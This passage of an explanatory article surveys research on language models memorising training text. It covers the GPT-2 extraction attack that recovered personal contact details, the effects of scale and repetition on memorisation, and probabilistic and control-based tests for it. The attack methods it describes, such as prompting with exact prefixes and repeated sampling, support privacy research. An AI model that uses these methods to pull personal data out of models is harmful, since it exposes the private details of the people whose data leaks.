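These add up to 734 hits, but different scores often picked the same sample, which leaves 604 distinct ones, about a third of the 1,800. The best combination, zlib with web snippets, was right 67% of the time, and the worst, plain perplexity with a decaying temperature, 3%. Zlib came first and plain perplexity last for all three ways of generating text.

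Using zlib, the score with the highest hit rate, the researchers mostly found common text, such as news headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string of the kind that computers generate as identifiers. With the Small and Medium scores, they found 13 and 10 such strings. Comparison with a smaller model may therefore be more useful to an attacker seeking rare personal data than its hit rate suggests.

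A later test seems to contradict this, but it measured resemblance to the source page, which is not the same as memorisation. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-2 continue 14,000 web snippets and measured how closely each continuation resembled the text that followed the snippet on the original page. Among the original scores, the zlib ratio again agreed best with this measure, with a correlation of 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement), while the small-model ratio had a correlation of only 0.05. One of the two successes they print is an alphabetical list of countries, which is the sort of text that comparison with a smaller model should remove. Their measure would also count a passage memorised from another page as a failure.

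Comparison scores lose most of their advantage when an attacker already has the true prefix. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) took 1,000 passages from the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 possible continuations and used different scores to pick one. With their best generation method, plain likelihood picked the exact continuation for 50.8% of the passages, zlib for 50.1% and the lowercase score for 43.7%. This is probably because all 20 candidates continue the same passage, so the score does not have to separate a phone number from software licences and endless repetitions. Comparison scores are useful when the attacker is sorting through unrelated samples, as in the GPT-2 attack.

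The hit rates do not show that membership inference works well on arbitrary text, either. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 so that they could run one of the strongest known attacks. Under typical training conditions, a text from the training data scored higher than one from outside it less than 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers then took the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently identified as training data for one model. Of these, 713 were training data, but the researchers could not extract any of them with a realistic number of attempts. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The GPT-2 team had an easier problem, because they scored only text that the model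 had already produced.

### Whose data came out?

Wallace and colleagues answer the question in their title, "Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?", with "Most likely not." Of the 604 memorised samples, 46 contained names of individuals, not counting people in the news. Another count found 32 with contact details such as phone numbers, addresses or social media accounts, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. They report that about 13% of the memorised samples contained names or contact details. They seem to have added 46 and 32 to get this figure, which would count a sample twice if it contained both.

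The main example is a man identified only as Peter W. Given a web snippet that starts "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg", the name of a town in Pennsylvania, GPT-2 produced his correct name, work address, email address, phone number and fax number. A search found these details on only six web pages, where he had posted them for a software project.

Some of the samples attached real names to invented events. In one, GPT-2 generated a news story about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and named as the murderer a man who had died in an unrelated shooting in 2016. In another, it made up a conversation about transgender rights between two real users of IRC, an online chat system. Their usernames appeared only twice on the web, both times in private chat logs leaked during a harassment campaign. A check for copied passages would find the names but miss the false statements about these people, which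 may harm them more than publishing their correct phone numbers would.

### Memorised from a single document

A passage that occurs on thousands of pages is unlikely to be secret, so Carlini and colleagues wanted a definition of memorisation that accounts for rarity. They call it k-eidetic memorisation, after eidetic memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once.

The definition has two parts. First, a string $s$ of length $N$ is extractable if there is some prefix $c$ after which it is the most likely continuation of that length:

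$$s = \underset{s' : |s'| = N}{\arg\max} \; \Pr(s' \mid c)$$

Nobody can check every possible continuation of a long prefix, so in practice the researchers accept whatever a standard sampling method produces. Second, the string must occur in at most $k$ of the documents in the training data $X$:

$$|\{x \in X : s \subseteq x\}| \le k$$

The team used only short prompts, to exclude prompts that supply a text and ask the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a different test.

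A lower $k$ is more worrying. If Maren Holt's number appears only on the choir's page and GPT-2 can produce it, the number is 1-eidetic memorised. Each web page counts as one document in GPT-2's training data, however many times the number occurs on it.

The researchers extracted several strings that each occurred in only one training document, including the usernames of six people in an IRC conversation. They also list nine random-looking strings, 10 to 87 characters long, each from a single document. Such strings are especially good evidence of memorisation because there is almost no chance of guessing them. The researchers found 21 random number sequences with at least 50 bits of randomness, which means the chance of guessing any one of them is at most about 1 in a quadrillion.

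The model processed each of the nine strings many times, even though each appeared in only one document. The strings occurred between 10 and 311 times within their documents. The longest occurred only 10 times, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over the data, so the model would have processed even that string about 120 times. Carlini reports that many of the personal details also each appeared in only one document, but that most of those documents repeated them.

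Such repetition can easily arise by accident. The model had memorised several web addresses from the emails of John Podesta, an American political adviser, which WikiLeaks had published. All of these addresses came from one training document. When people reply to an email, their software often copies the earlier messages below the reply, so an address that someone typed once could appear dozens of times. (The team used a page of repeated Reddit links to study how much repetition memorisation requires.)

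The study shows that a detail can be at risk without being widespread, but its nine examples are not evidence that GPT-2 memorised text it had processed only once. A phone number that appears once, on one page, would be harder to memorise than any of those examples.

### The same model, a different prompt

How much text comes out of a model depends heavily on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with the digits of pi, which GPT-2 had met many times in training:

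| Prompt | Decoding | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14159 | Greedy | 25 |
| 3.14159 | Search over several continuations | 500 |
| pi is 3.14159 | Greedy | 799 |
| e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159 | Greedy | 824 |

The model had the same parameters each time. Adding the words "pi is" to the prompt helped more than replacing greedy decoding with a method that tracks several possible continuations at once. Presumably "3.14159" on its own could appear on many kinds of page, and the extra words made a long list of digits a more likely continuation.

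The researchers could not reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorised samples that came from web snippets by prompting the model with the same snippet again, because random sampling usually produced different text. But when they gave the model all the text that had preceded each memorised passage, it reproduced nearly all of the passages with high probability. Starting from a memorised fragment of computer code, they extended it to an entire file of 1,450 lines.

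A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model will not reveal someone's personal data. GPT-2 might not give Maren Holt's number when asked for it, yet produce it when prompted with the exact words that precede it on the choir's page. An attacker who does not have those words may never find the right prompt, but another user could enter it by chance.

### What the number 604 does and does not measure

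Carlini and colleagues call the 604 samples an extremely loose lower bound on what GPT-2 had memorised. They checked only 1,800 of their 600,000 samples, because a person had to search for each one by hand. They used simple prompts, although the pi experiment suggests that better ones would have extracted much more. They also left out several working web addresses whose source they could not find.

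Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, later removed the need to check samples by hand. They generated a billion tokens with GPT-2, about six and a half times as many as the original team, and had a computer compare them with nine terabytes of web text. They found 165,628 different 50-token sequences that matched this text exactly. This count is not directly comparable with 604, because the sequences can overlap and a single memorised sample of 256 tokens contains 207 of them, but it is far more than the original team could have confirmed by hand. The true number may be higher, since Nasr and colleagues did not have GPT-2's training data and would have missed any memorised text absent from their own collection.

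The researchers found memorised text in 604 of the 1,800 samples they checked, or about a third. That rate doesn't apply to GPT-2's output in general, because they had picked those samples for looking memorised, all from the top 0.5% of a ranking. Out of all 600,000 samples, 604 is about 0.1%, which Wallace and colleagues call a very conservative estimate of how often GPT-2's output contains a long copied passage. The 16 samples with private individuals' contact details are about 1 in 37,500. Both figures are minimums, since nobody checked the other 598,200 samples.

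Even an exact count would not give the rate for ordinary use, because Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 empty prompts, near-random openings and scraps of web pages, while most people who use a language model have a task in mind. They were not trying to trick the model, and they argue that their results approximate the worst that well-meaning users might encounter. But someone who pastes in the first lines of a software licence will get memorised text far more often than 0.1% of the time, and someone who asks for a poem about their cat will probably get it less often.

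## Why are some passages memorised and others not?

Many researchers used to attribute memorisation to overfitting. A model overfits when it predicts its training text much better than new text, usually because training went on too long. Developers check for this by measuring the loss on held-back text. This loss falls at first, then rises once the model is mostly learning quirks of the training data. If memorisation were only a symptom of overfitting, developers could prevent it by stopping training when that loss reached its minimum.

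In their 2019 study, Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can memorise text while it is still getting better at predicting new text. They trained a small character-level model on 5% of the financial news text, so that it would overfit quickly, and tracked the exposure of a nine-digit canary. Exposure rose steeply while the loss on held-back text was still falling, and it peaked on the tenth pass through the data, when that loss reached its minimum. Exposure did not rise further once the model began to overfit, and by the 40th pass it was lower than at its peak.

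Standard remedies for overfitting did not prevent memorisation either. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, reduced the overfitting but had no effect on the canary's exposure. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no significant difference. The researchers also rounded each parameter of a trained model to one of 256 values, which cut its size to a quarter. Its loss rose only from 1.18 to 1.19, and they could still extract the canary.

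GPT-2 memorised passages although it hardly overfitted. Its average loss was only slightly lower on its training text than on new text, but a few memorised passages barely change an average. If a model has an average loss of 3 per token and memorises one passage in 10,000 so well that its loss there is zero, the average falls by only 0.0003. Overfitting is still a warning sign, but a model that hardly overfits may have memorised some passages.

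### Repeated links in a single document

The GPT-2 team found a natural experiment on the effect of repetition. One page in the training data, from the text-sharing site Pastebin, listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. Each link began the same way, followed by a random six-character code and a title. Because the links came from one document and had the same format, they differed mainly in how often they appeared.

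Carlini and colleagues prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the opening shared by 13 links, generated 10,000 continuations with each model, and checked which links were reproduced exactly. For links that a model did not reproduce, they made the task easier by supplying the six-character code and using a search that tracks several continuations at once.

| Version of GPT-2 | Links reproduced from the opening alone | Further links reproduced with the code |
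|---|---|---|
| XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 10 | 0 |
| Medium (about 340 million) | 4 | 4 |
| Small (about 120 million) | 0 | 1 |

GPT-2 XL reproduced every link that appeared 33 times or more, and none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer. The small model could not reproduce even a link that appeared 359 times without help.

The threshold of 33 does not apply to all passages. Counting every pass through the data, GPT-2 XL processed a link that appeared 33 times about 400 times, but it memorised the 87-character string mentioned earlier after only about 120. The medium model reproduced without help links that appeared 56 and 64 times, but missed one that appeared 72 times even with the code. Repetition clearly matters, but some other property of a passage must matter too.

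### How memorisation grows with size, repetition and context

Thirteen links are a small sample. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection, so the researchers could use discoverable extraction, which gives the model a real training prefix and checks whether it produces the true suffix. They used greedy decoding and counted a success only if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, were all correct.

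They found that the extraction rate has a roughly log-linear relationship with each of three factors. Each time a factor is multiplied by a given number, the extraction rate rises by about the same number of percentage points.

- With ten times as many parameters, the rate rose by 19 percentage points, which works out at about 6 points for each doubling.
- Passages that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract. The models rarely reproduced those that occurred only a few times.
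- For the largest model, the rate rose from 33% with a 50-token prefix to 65% with a 450-token prefix.

Larger models are better at predicting any text, so the researchers checked that the first result was due to memorisation. They gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's success rate also did not grow with model size.

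The effect of the prefix fits what the GPT-2 team found with pi, where a more specific prompt led the model to produce more digits. When only a long prefix reveals a memorised passage, the passage is harder for attackers to exploit and for developers to find.

These percentages don't measure the share of the Pile that a model memorised, because the researchers deliberately included many highly repeated passages. When they sampled 1,000-token passages at random, they could extract the last 50 tokens of 7% of them from the largest model and 4% from the smallest, compared with 2% from GPT-2 XL. They concluded that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

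"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" predicted in 2022 that memorisation would get worse as models grew. In its tests of OPT, a family of models from Meta, memorisation also rose with size, but it was far lower overall. However, the OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is over 500 times smaller. OPT's developers had removed repeated text and used a somewhat different collection, and the tests did not show which of these explained the gap. Size is therefore a good guide to memorisation among models trained on the same data, but a poor way to compare models from different developers.

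Later work has also changed how researchers count repetition. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes research on "mosaic memory", which found that models can piece a passage together from partly overlapping versions of it. If Maren Holt's number appears in 30 slightly different notices, a search for exact copies of any one notice would find only one, but all 30 could help the model memorise the number.

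The choice of greedy decoding also now looks harder to justify. Carlini and colleagues compared it with a search over 100 continuations, which raised the extraction rate by just under 2 percentage points on average, but they did not test random sampling. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leakage. They also list why larger models memorise more as an open question.

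### When in training the passage appears

A model can lose some of what it has memorised. In one of the 2019 experiments, the researchers placed a canary near the start of the data and kept the data in the same order on every pass. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary, then fell gradually until the next pass. The jumps outweighed the losses, so exposure reached about 3 bits after one pass and 8 after three.

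Xiong and colleagues report that several later studies found the same pattern in larger models. These models tended to forget text from early in training unless it came up again, perhaps because later updates overwrote what they had stored. Text from the end of training would then be at the greatest risk of extraction.

However, earlier passages can be more exposed than later ones if the updates shrink towards the end of training, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found with their four-digit codes. A late passage has less time to be overwritten, but small updates leave a weaker trace of it.

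### How many bits can a model store?

Model size matters partly because parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. To measure this limit, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, defined memorisation as compression. A model has memorised a passage to the extent that it allows a shorter encoding of the passage than general knowledge would. If $\hat\theta$ is the trained model and $\theta$ a reference model that stands for general knowledge, the memorised information in bits is

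$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\; p(x \mid \theta)\}}{p(x \mid \theta)}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the last four digits of Maren Holt's number a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the trained model gives them 0.3. The ratio is 3,000, so the trained model has memorised about 11.6 of the 13.3 bits in those digits. If both models gave the digits the same probability, this figure would be zero.

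The researchers then trained small GPT-style models on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits. As they enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

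Other experiments have given lower figures:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on invented facts.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found about 0.8.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can train instead of the whole model. That figure may be below the adapter's true capacity.

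The 3.6 figure evidently depends on the material and the training, but it is useful for rough calculations. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have memorised more than a tiny fraction of its training text.

This limit does little to protect any one person, though. A random 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, which would take up the capacity of 15 parameters. The same model could in principle hold more than 500 million card numbers. Capacity limits how much a model can memorise in total, but it does not determine which passages it memorises.

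Morris and colleagues have some evidence on that second question from carefully deduplicated real web text. When the training set was very small, their models could complete every training passage from a 32-token prefix. With enough text, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never processed, so on average, training on a passage no longer helped the models complete it.

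The researchers trained a model with 20 million parameters past its capacity on mostly English text, and the passages with the rarest words were usually the most memorised. Of the 20 most memorised passages, 17 contained text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. Presumably a rare token is a good cue because few passages contain it and the model has little general knowledge of Japanese. An unusual surname or email address might also be a good cue, but the researchers did not test this, and they caution that their results may not apply to other data and models.

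### Does a model have to memorise to be accurate?

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that a model may need to memorise rare examples to be accurate, so memorising them isn't necessarily a flaw in how developers train it. His argument is about classification, where a program learns to assign labels. He counts an example's label as memorised if the program predicts it after training on that example but would be unlikely to predict it otherwise.

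Suppose a developer trains a program to label emails by language, and only one training email is in Faroese. If the program ignores that label as a possible mistake, it will mislabel later Faroese emails. One rare language makes little difference to overall accuracy, but real data often has a "long tail" of many rare categories that together make up a substantial share of cases. A program that ignores every category with only one training example will get many of those cases wrong.

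The program also cannot distinguish a useful rare example from a useless one. If someone has labelled a garbled email as Faroese by mistake, nothing in the training data reveals the error. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, therefore describes both kinds as likely to be memorised, although only the useful kind helps with new cases.

At most, Feldman's argument explains why ordinary training does not filter out random card numbers. It does not show that a model needs to memorise them. Memorising the Faroese email helps a model with later Faroese emails, but memorising one person's card number does not help it predict anyone else's. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help a model deal with new combinations of them, but this does not help with random digits either.

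*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020), which Feldman co-wrote, proves a stronger result that is closer to the card-number case. For some tasks, every sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. The intuition is that a single example of a category doesn't show which of its features the whole category shares, so the learner has to keep them all. The paper mentions social security numbers as an example of the irrelevant details that models seem to memorise.

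But the proof applies to simplified tasks, including a version of next-symbol prediction, and not to models trained on ordinary text. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

The 2019 experiments suggest that a model does not need to memorise random numbers to predict text accurately. Carlini and colleagues trained models of the same size with different batch sizes, the number of examples that the model processes before each update. For one size of model, those trained with batches of 128 memorised the canary, a random number inserted into the training text, more strongly (average exposure 32.5) than those trained with batches of 16 (9.0). Yet the models predicted new text almost equally well.

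### Models that fill in blanks

All the models discussed so far, apart from the classifiers in Feldman's argument, generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a text full of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model of each kind with 1.1 billion parameters, using the same data and computing budget. They then fine-tuned both for one pass over the Enron emails and tested them on 3,000 email addresses, giving each model the 100 tokens before each address.

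For 213 of the addresses, the left-to-right model had at least an even chance of producing the address within 10,000 attempts, compared with 16 for the diffusion model. The researchers suggest that training on randomly placed blanks makes it harder to learn long unbroken passages. The 2022 study found a similar gap with T5, an older model that also learned by filling in blanks. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorised 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times, against 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size, though the two tests were not identical.

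Larger diffusion models also leaked more addresses, so size has a similar effect in both kinds of model. The number of steps also matters. LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, leaked 9 addresses when it filled in all the blanks at once and 179 when it filled them in one at a time. With more steps, each correct token can help the model predict the next.

A test that supplies only a prefix may underestimate what a diffusion model has memorised, because such a model can also use the text after a blank. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA and another diffusion model for five passes, then showed them 50 tokens of each 100-token passage. They extracted up to three times as many passages when they showed 25 tokens from each end as when they showed the first 50.

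Another experiment assumed that the attacker has a copy of the training emails with the personal details blacked out. Given all the surrounding text, LLaDA correctly filled in 40.5% of the missing email addresses. Llama 2, a left-to-right model of similar size, produced 35.9% of them with greedy decoding from the preceding text alone. But when the attacker could also use the text after the gap to choose among Llama 2's guesses, Llama 2 again leaked more than LLaDA.

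## How is memorisation measured, and what counts as proof of it?

The standard test of memorisation is discoverable extraction, as in the 2022 study of GPT-Neo. The model usually gets 50 tokens of a training passage and must produce the next 50 exactly with greedy decoding. Google and Meta have published such results in their reports on the Gemini and Llama models.

Testing whether greedy decoding reproduces a passage takes little compute and gives a yes-or-no result, but it can miss a passage that the model would often produce in ordinary use. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct next token was only the model's second choice, so the output stopped matching. If greedy decoding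 had taken the correct token there, every later token would have been the model's first choice. When the model sampled from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so someone repeating the prompt would need about six attempts on average.

### Probabilistic extraction

Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring how many attempts it takes to extract a passage. This matters for personal data because an attacker can often check a phone number or card number elsewhere, so one correct output among many wrong ones may be enough.

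If the model has a probability $q$ of producing the suffix on each attempt, the probability that it appears at least once in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-q)^n$. For this to reach a chosen level $p$, the number of attempts must be at least

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

The table gives the attempts needed for a 95% chance of success.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 16.2% | 17 |
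| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The researcher can compute $q$ from the probabilities of the suffix's tokens in a single pass through the model, without running it 2,995 times. For 250 passages from Wikipedia, the formula agreed with the results when researchers generated 1,000 samples for each passage.

In a test on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of them with greedy decoding. With sampling and unlimited attempts, the share rose to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The standard test, which uses greedy decoding, can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling, whatever the number of attempts.

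The standard test, which uses greedy decoding, exaggerates the risk from someone who samples from the model only a few times. Suppose a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.94. Greedy decoding will produce the suffix every time, but sampling will produce it only about once in 22 attempts, because 0.94^50 is about 0.045. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of passages. With sampling, an attacker needed more than 17 attempts before a larger share of passages had at least an even chance of appearing.

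Hayes and colleagues decline to say how many attempts should count as a realistic threat, because the answer depends on what the passage contains. A developer might tolerate a stock phrase that appears once in ten attempts, but not a home address that appears once in 10,000.

### Near-verbatim matches

Exact matching is also too strict for many purposes. A model that reproduces a page with one comma missing has clearly stored it, yet its output fails the standard test. Researchers usually address this by allowing a small edit distance, which is the fewest tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the original.

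Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, had a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage exactly. Two slightly different versions, one of them the greedy output, had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%. The chance of getting the passage exactly or nearly right was therefore at least 35.8%, the sum of the three.

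Adding up all the near matches is impossible, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two places. Estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 samples for a single passage. The researchers instead follow the 20 most promising continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. This gives a minimum for the true total, at about the cost of 20 samples. On Wikipedia passages, the share that OLMo 2 32B had at least a 0.1% chance of producing rose from 1.42% for exact matches to 2.57% with near matches. (OLMo 2 is a family of open models whose training data is public.)

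Near matches are less useful for personal data, because a tolerance of five tokens could accept an output in which only the phone number is wrong. But if a model changes "ring Maren Holt" to "call Maren Holt" and gets the number right, the leak is just as serious, so a test for leaked phone numbers should allow the wording to vary while requiring the exact digits.

### Matches that prove nothing

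All these tests measure how readily a model produces a piece of training text, but none of them alone shows that memorisation is the reason.

A model can reproduce training text without having memorised it, most clearly when the prompt contains that text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave passages to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a version that follows instructions, and asked it to repeat them word for word. It reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages that Wikipedia published after its training. The model was copying from the prompt in both cases, so the 70.1% is not evidence of memorisation.

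The same problem can affect methods that researchers actually use. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and four co-authors proposed that a model has memorised a text if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. A computer searches for such a prompt, which usually looks like gibberish. Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B, with a slightly looser rule for success. A 14-token prompt made the model produce the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But a 22-token prompt also made it produce a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. That prompt included several of Brunson's words. Success with this method is therefore not evidence that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have done so.

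Short matches are a more common source of error, because any good language model can sometimes correctly predict the next ten tokens of an encyclopedia article it hasn't memorised. Cooper and colleagues list several studies that count short matches as extraction without checking how often they also occur with text the model wasn't trained on.

### Can a model complete text it never trained on?

Even long matches may be poor evidence of memorisation. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the passage and see whether it can still reproduce it. The survey by Xiong and colleagues calls the difference this makes "counterfactual memorisation". Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a large scale in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

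Researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it correctly produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted the completed sequences from the data, retrained the models from scratch and repeated the test. The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

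When the researchers traced some of these completions, they found near-copies in the training data every time. Their filter had deleted only exact 50-token matches, so a copy with one changed word would have survived. When they also deleted any text that shared just five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the share fell to about 1%. Much of what remained was patterns that a model can continue without memorising them, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively inventing the missing text.

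The kind of text that models memorise helps to explain the 40%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and found that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text exists in many slightly different versions.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues exploited this gap. They took recent texts that existing models could not have been trained on, such as a social media post and an excerpt from a news article, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. They replaced about half the tokens with random ones in some copies and switched letters between capitals and lower case in others. They then fine-tuned models on the damaged copies. Even a model with only half a billion parameters learned to reproduce a text exactly from copies with half the original tokens missing. Training on short pieces of the text mostly failed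 to produce this result.

Liu and colleagues dispute the common rule that a text belongs to the training data only if the data contains a long enough run of its exact tokens. They do not claim that reproducing a text is weak evidence that a model trained on it. The damaged copies fail the rule's test but obviously carry the text's content, much like the 30 slightly different notices with Maren Holt's number.

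Cooper and colleagues begin their reply by counting a passage as part of the training data if the data contains anything within a chosen edit distance of it. By that definition, many of the completions that Liu and colleagues observed are ordinary memorisation. Morris and colleagues found that their models completed training passages and unseen ones at almost the same rate once the dataset was large enough. Cooper and colleagues make the same criticism of this result, arguing that the unseen passages may have included near-copies of training text.

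### The matched comparison

A model's ability to produce a passage is evidence of memorisation only if it exceeds the model's ability to produce similar text it was not trained on. Cooper and colleagues call these unseen texts controls.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has memorised the choir's notice with Maren Holt's phone number:

1. The researcher collects controls, say 999 notices from similar groups, all published after the model's training. They should resemble the choir's notice in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable they are.
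2. The researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, the chance of wrongly declaring an unseen notice memorised. Here it is 1%.
3. The researcher applies exactly the same procedure to all 1,000 notices, with the same kind of prompt and the same decoding method. Each gets a score, normally the probability that the model produces its suffix.
4. The tenth-highest score among the controls becomes the threshold. The researcher declares the choir's notice memorised only if its score is higher.

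The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the choir's notice were also unseen, nothing would distinguish it from the controls, and it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten would be 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, with $N$ controls and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $K$th-highest control score, where

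$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor$$

and the false-positive rate is at most $K/(N+1)$. The test cannot promise a rate below $1/(N+1)$, so a stricter standard of proof requires more controls.

Setting the threshold from the controls' scores handles the "repeat after me" prompt without a special rule. With that prompt, the controls score as highly as the training passages, so the threshold rises and almost nothing passes. The same happens with short, easily guessed suffixes. Canary tests already include a similar comparison, because exposure ranks the planted number against all the numbers that were not planted.

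The guarantee is an average over possible sets of controls, so a researcher with an unlucky set will have a somewhat higher error rate. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate would lie between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of possible sets. The guarantee also applies to one passage at a time, so someone who tests a million unseen passages at 0.1% should expect about 1,000 false alarms.

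### How much of the standard result survives

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. Every prefix was 50 tokens long. The table gives results for greedy decoding and exact matches. The floor is the rate at which the same test flags text the model was not trained on.

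| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

With ten-token suffixes, the model reproduced 377 of the 5,000 training passages. About 92 would be expected without any memorisation, but the comparison cannot show which ones. With 50-token suffixes, the estimate of successes expected without memorisation came from a single control, which contained text from before the cutoff. The standard test therefore works well at its usual suffix length, at least on Wikipedia.

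The longer test finds more memorisation when both tests are held to the same false-positive rate, although the shorter one appears to find ten times as much. When the researchers used probabilities instead of greedy decoding and set the false-positive rate at 0.1%, a ten-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised. A 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009, because the model almost never gives an unseen passage of that length a probability that high. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they found memorisation in 2.64% of passages with the longer suffix and 1.06% with the shorter.

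Longer matches are stronger evidence of memorisation because longer passages are harder to guess. A short match can also be strong evidence if the secret is random enough, as a 16-digit card number can be. Names and email addresses can be easier to guess, since the prompt may contain cues to them.

### Memorised but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B, comparing each with a newer book by the same author. They set the threshold for memorisation at the score of the highest-scoring passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works. One of the newer books, a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe. This version of the test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because it compares two particular books rather than samples from a larger population.

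The thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to produce with 95% confidence, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

They therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a passage is extractably memorised only if its score exceeds the threshold from a matched comparison and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if near matches count.

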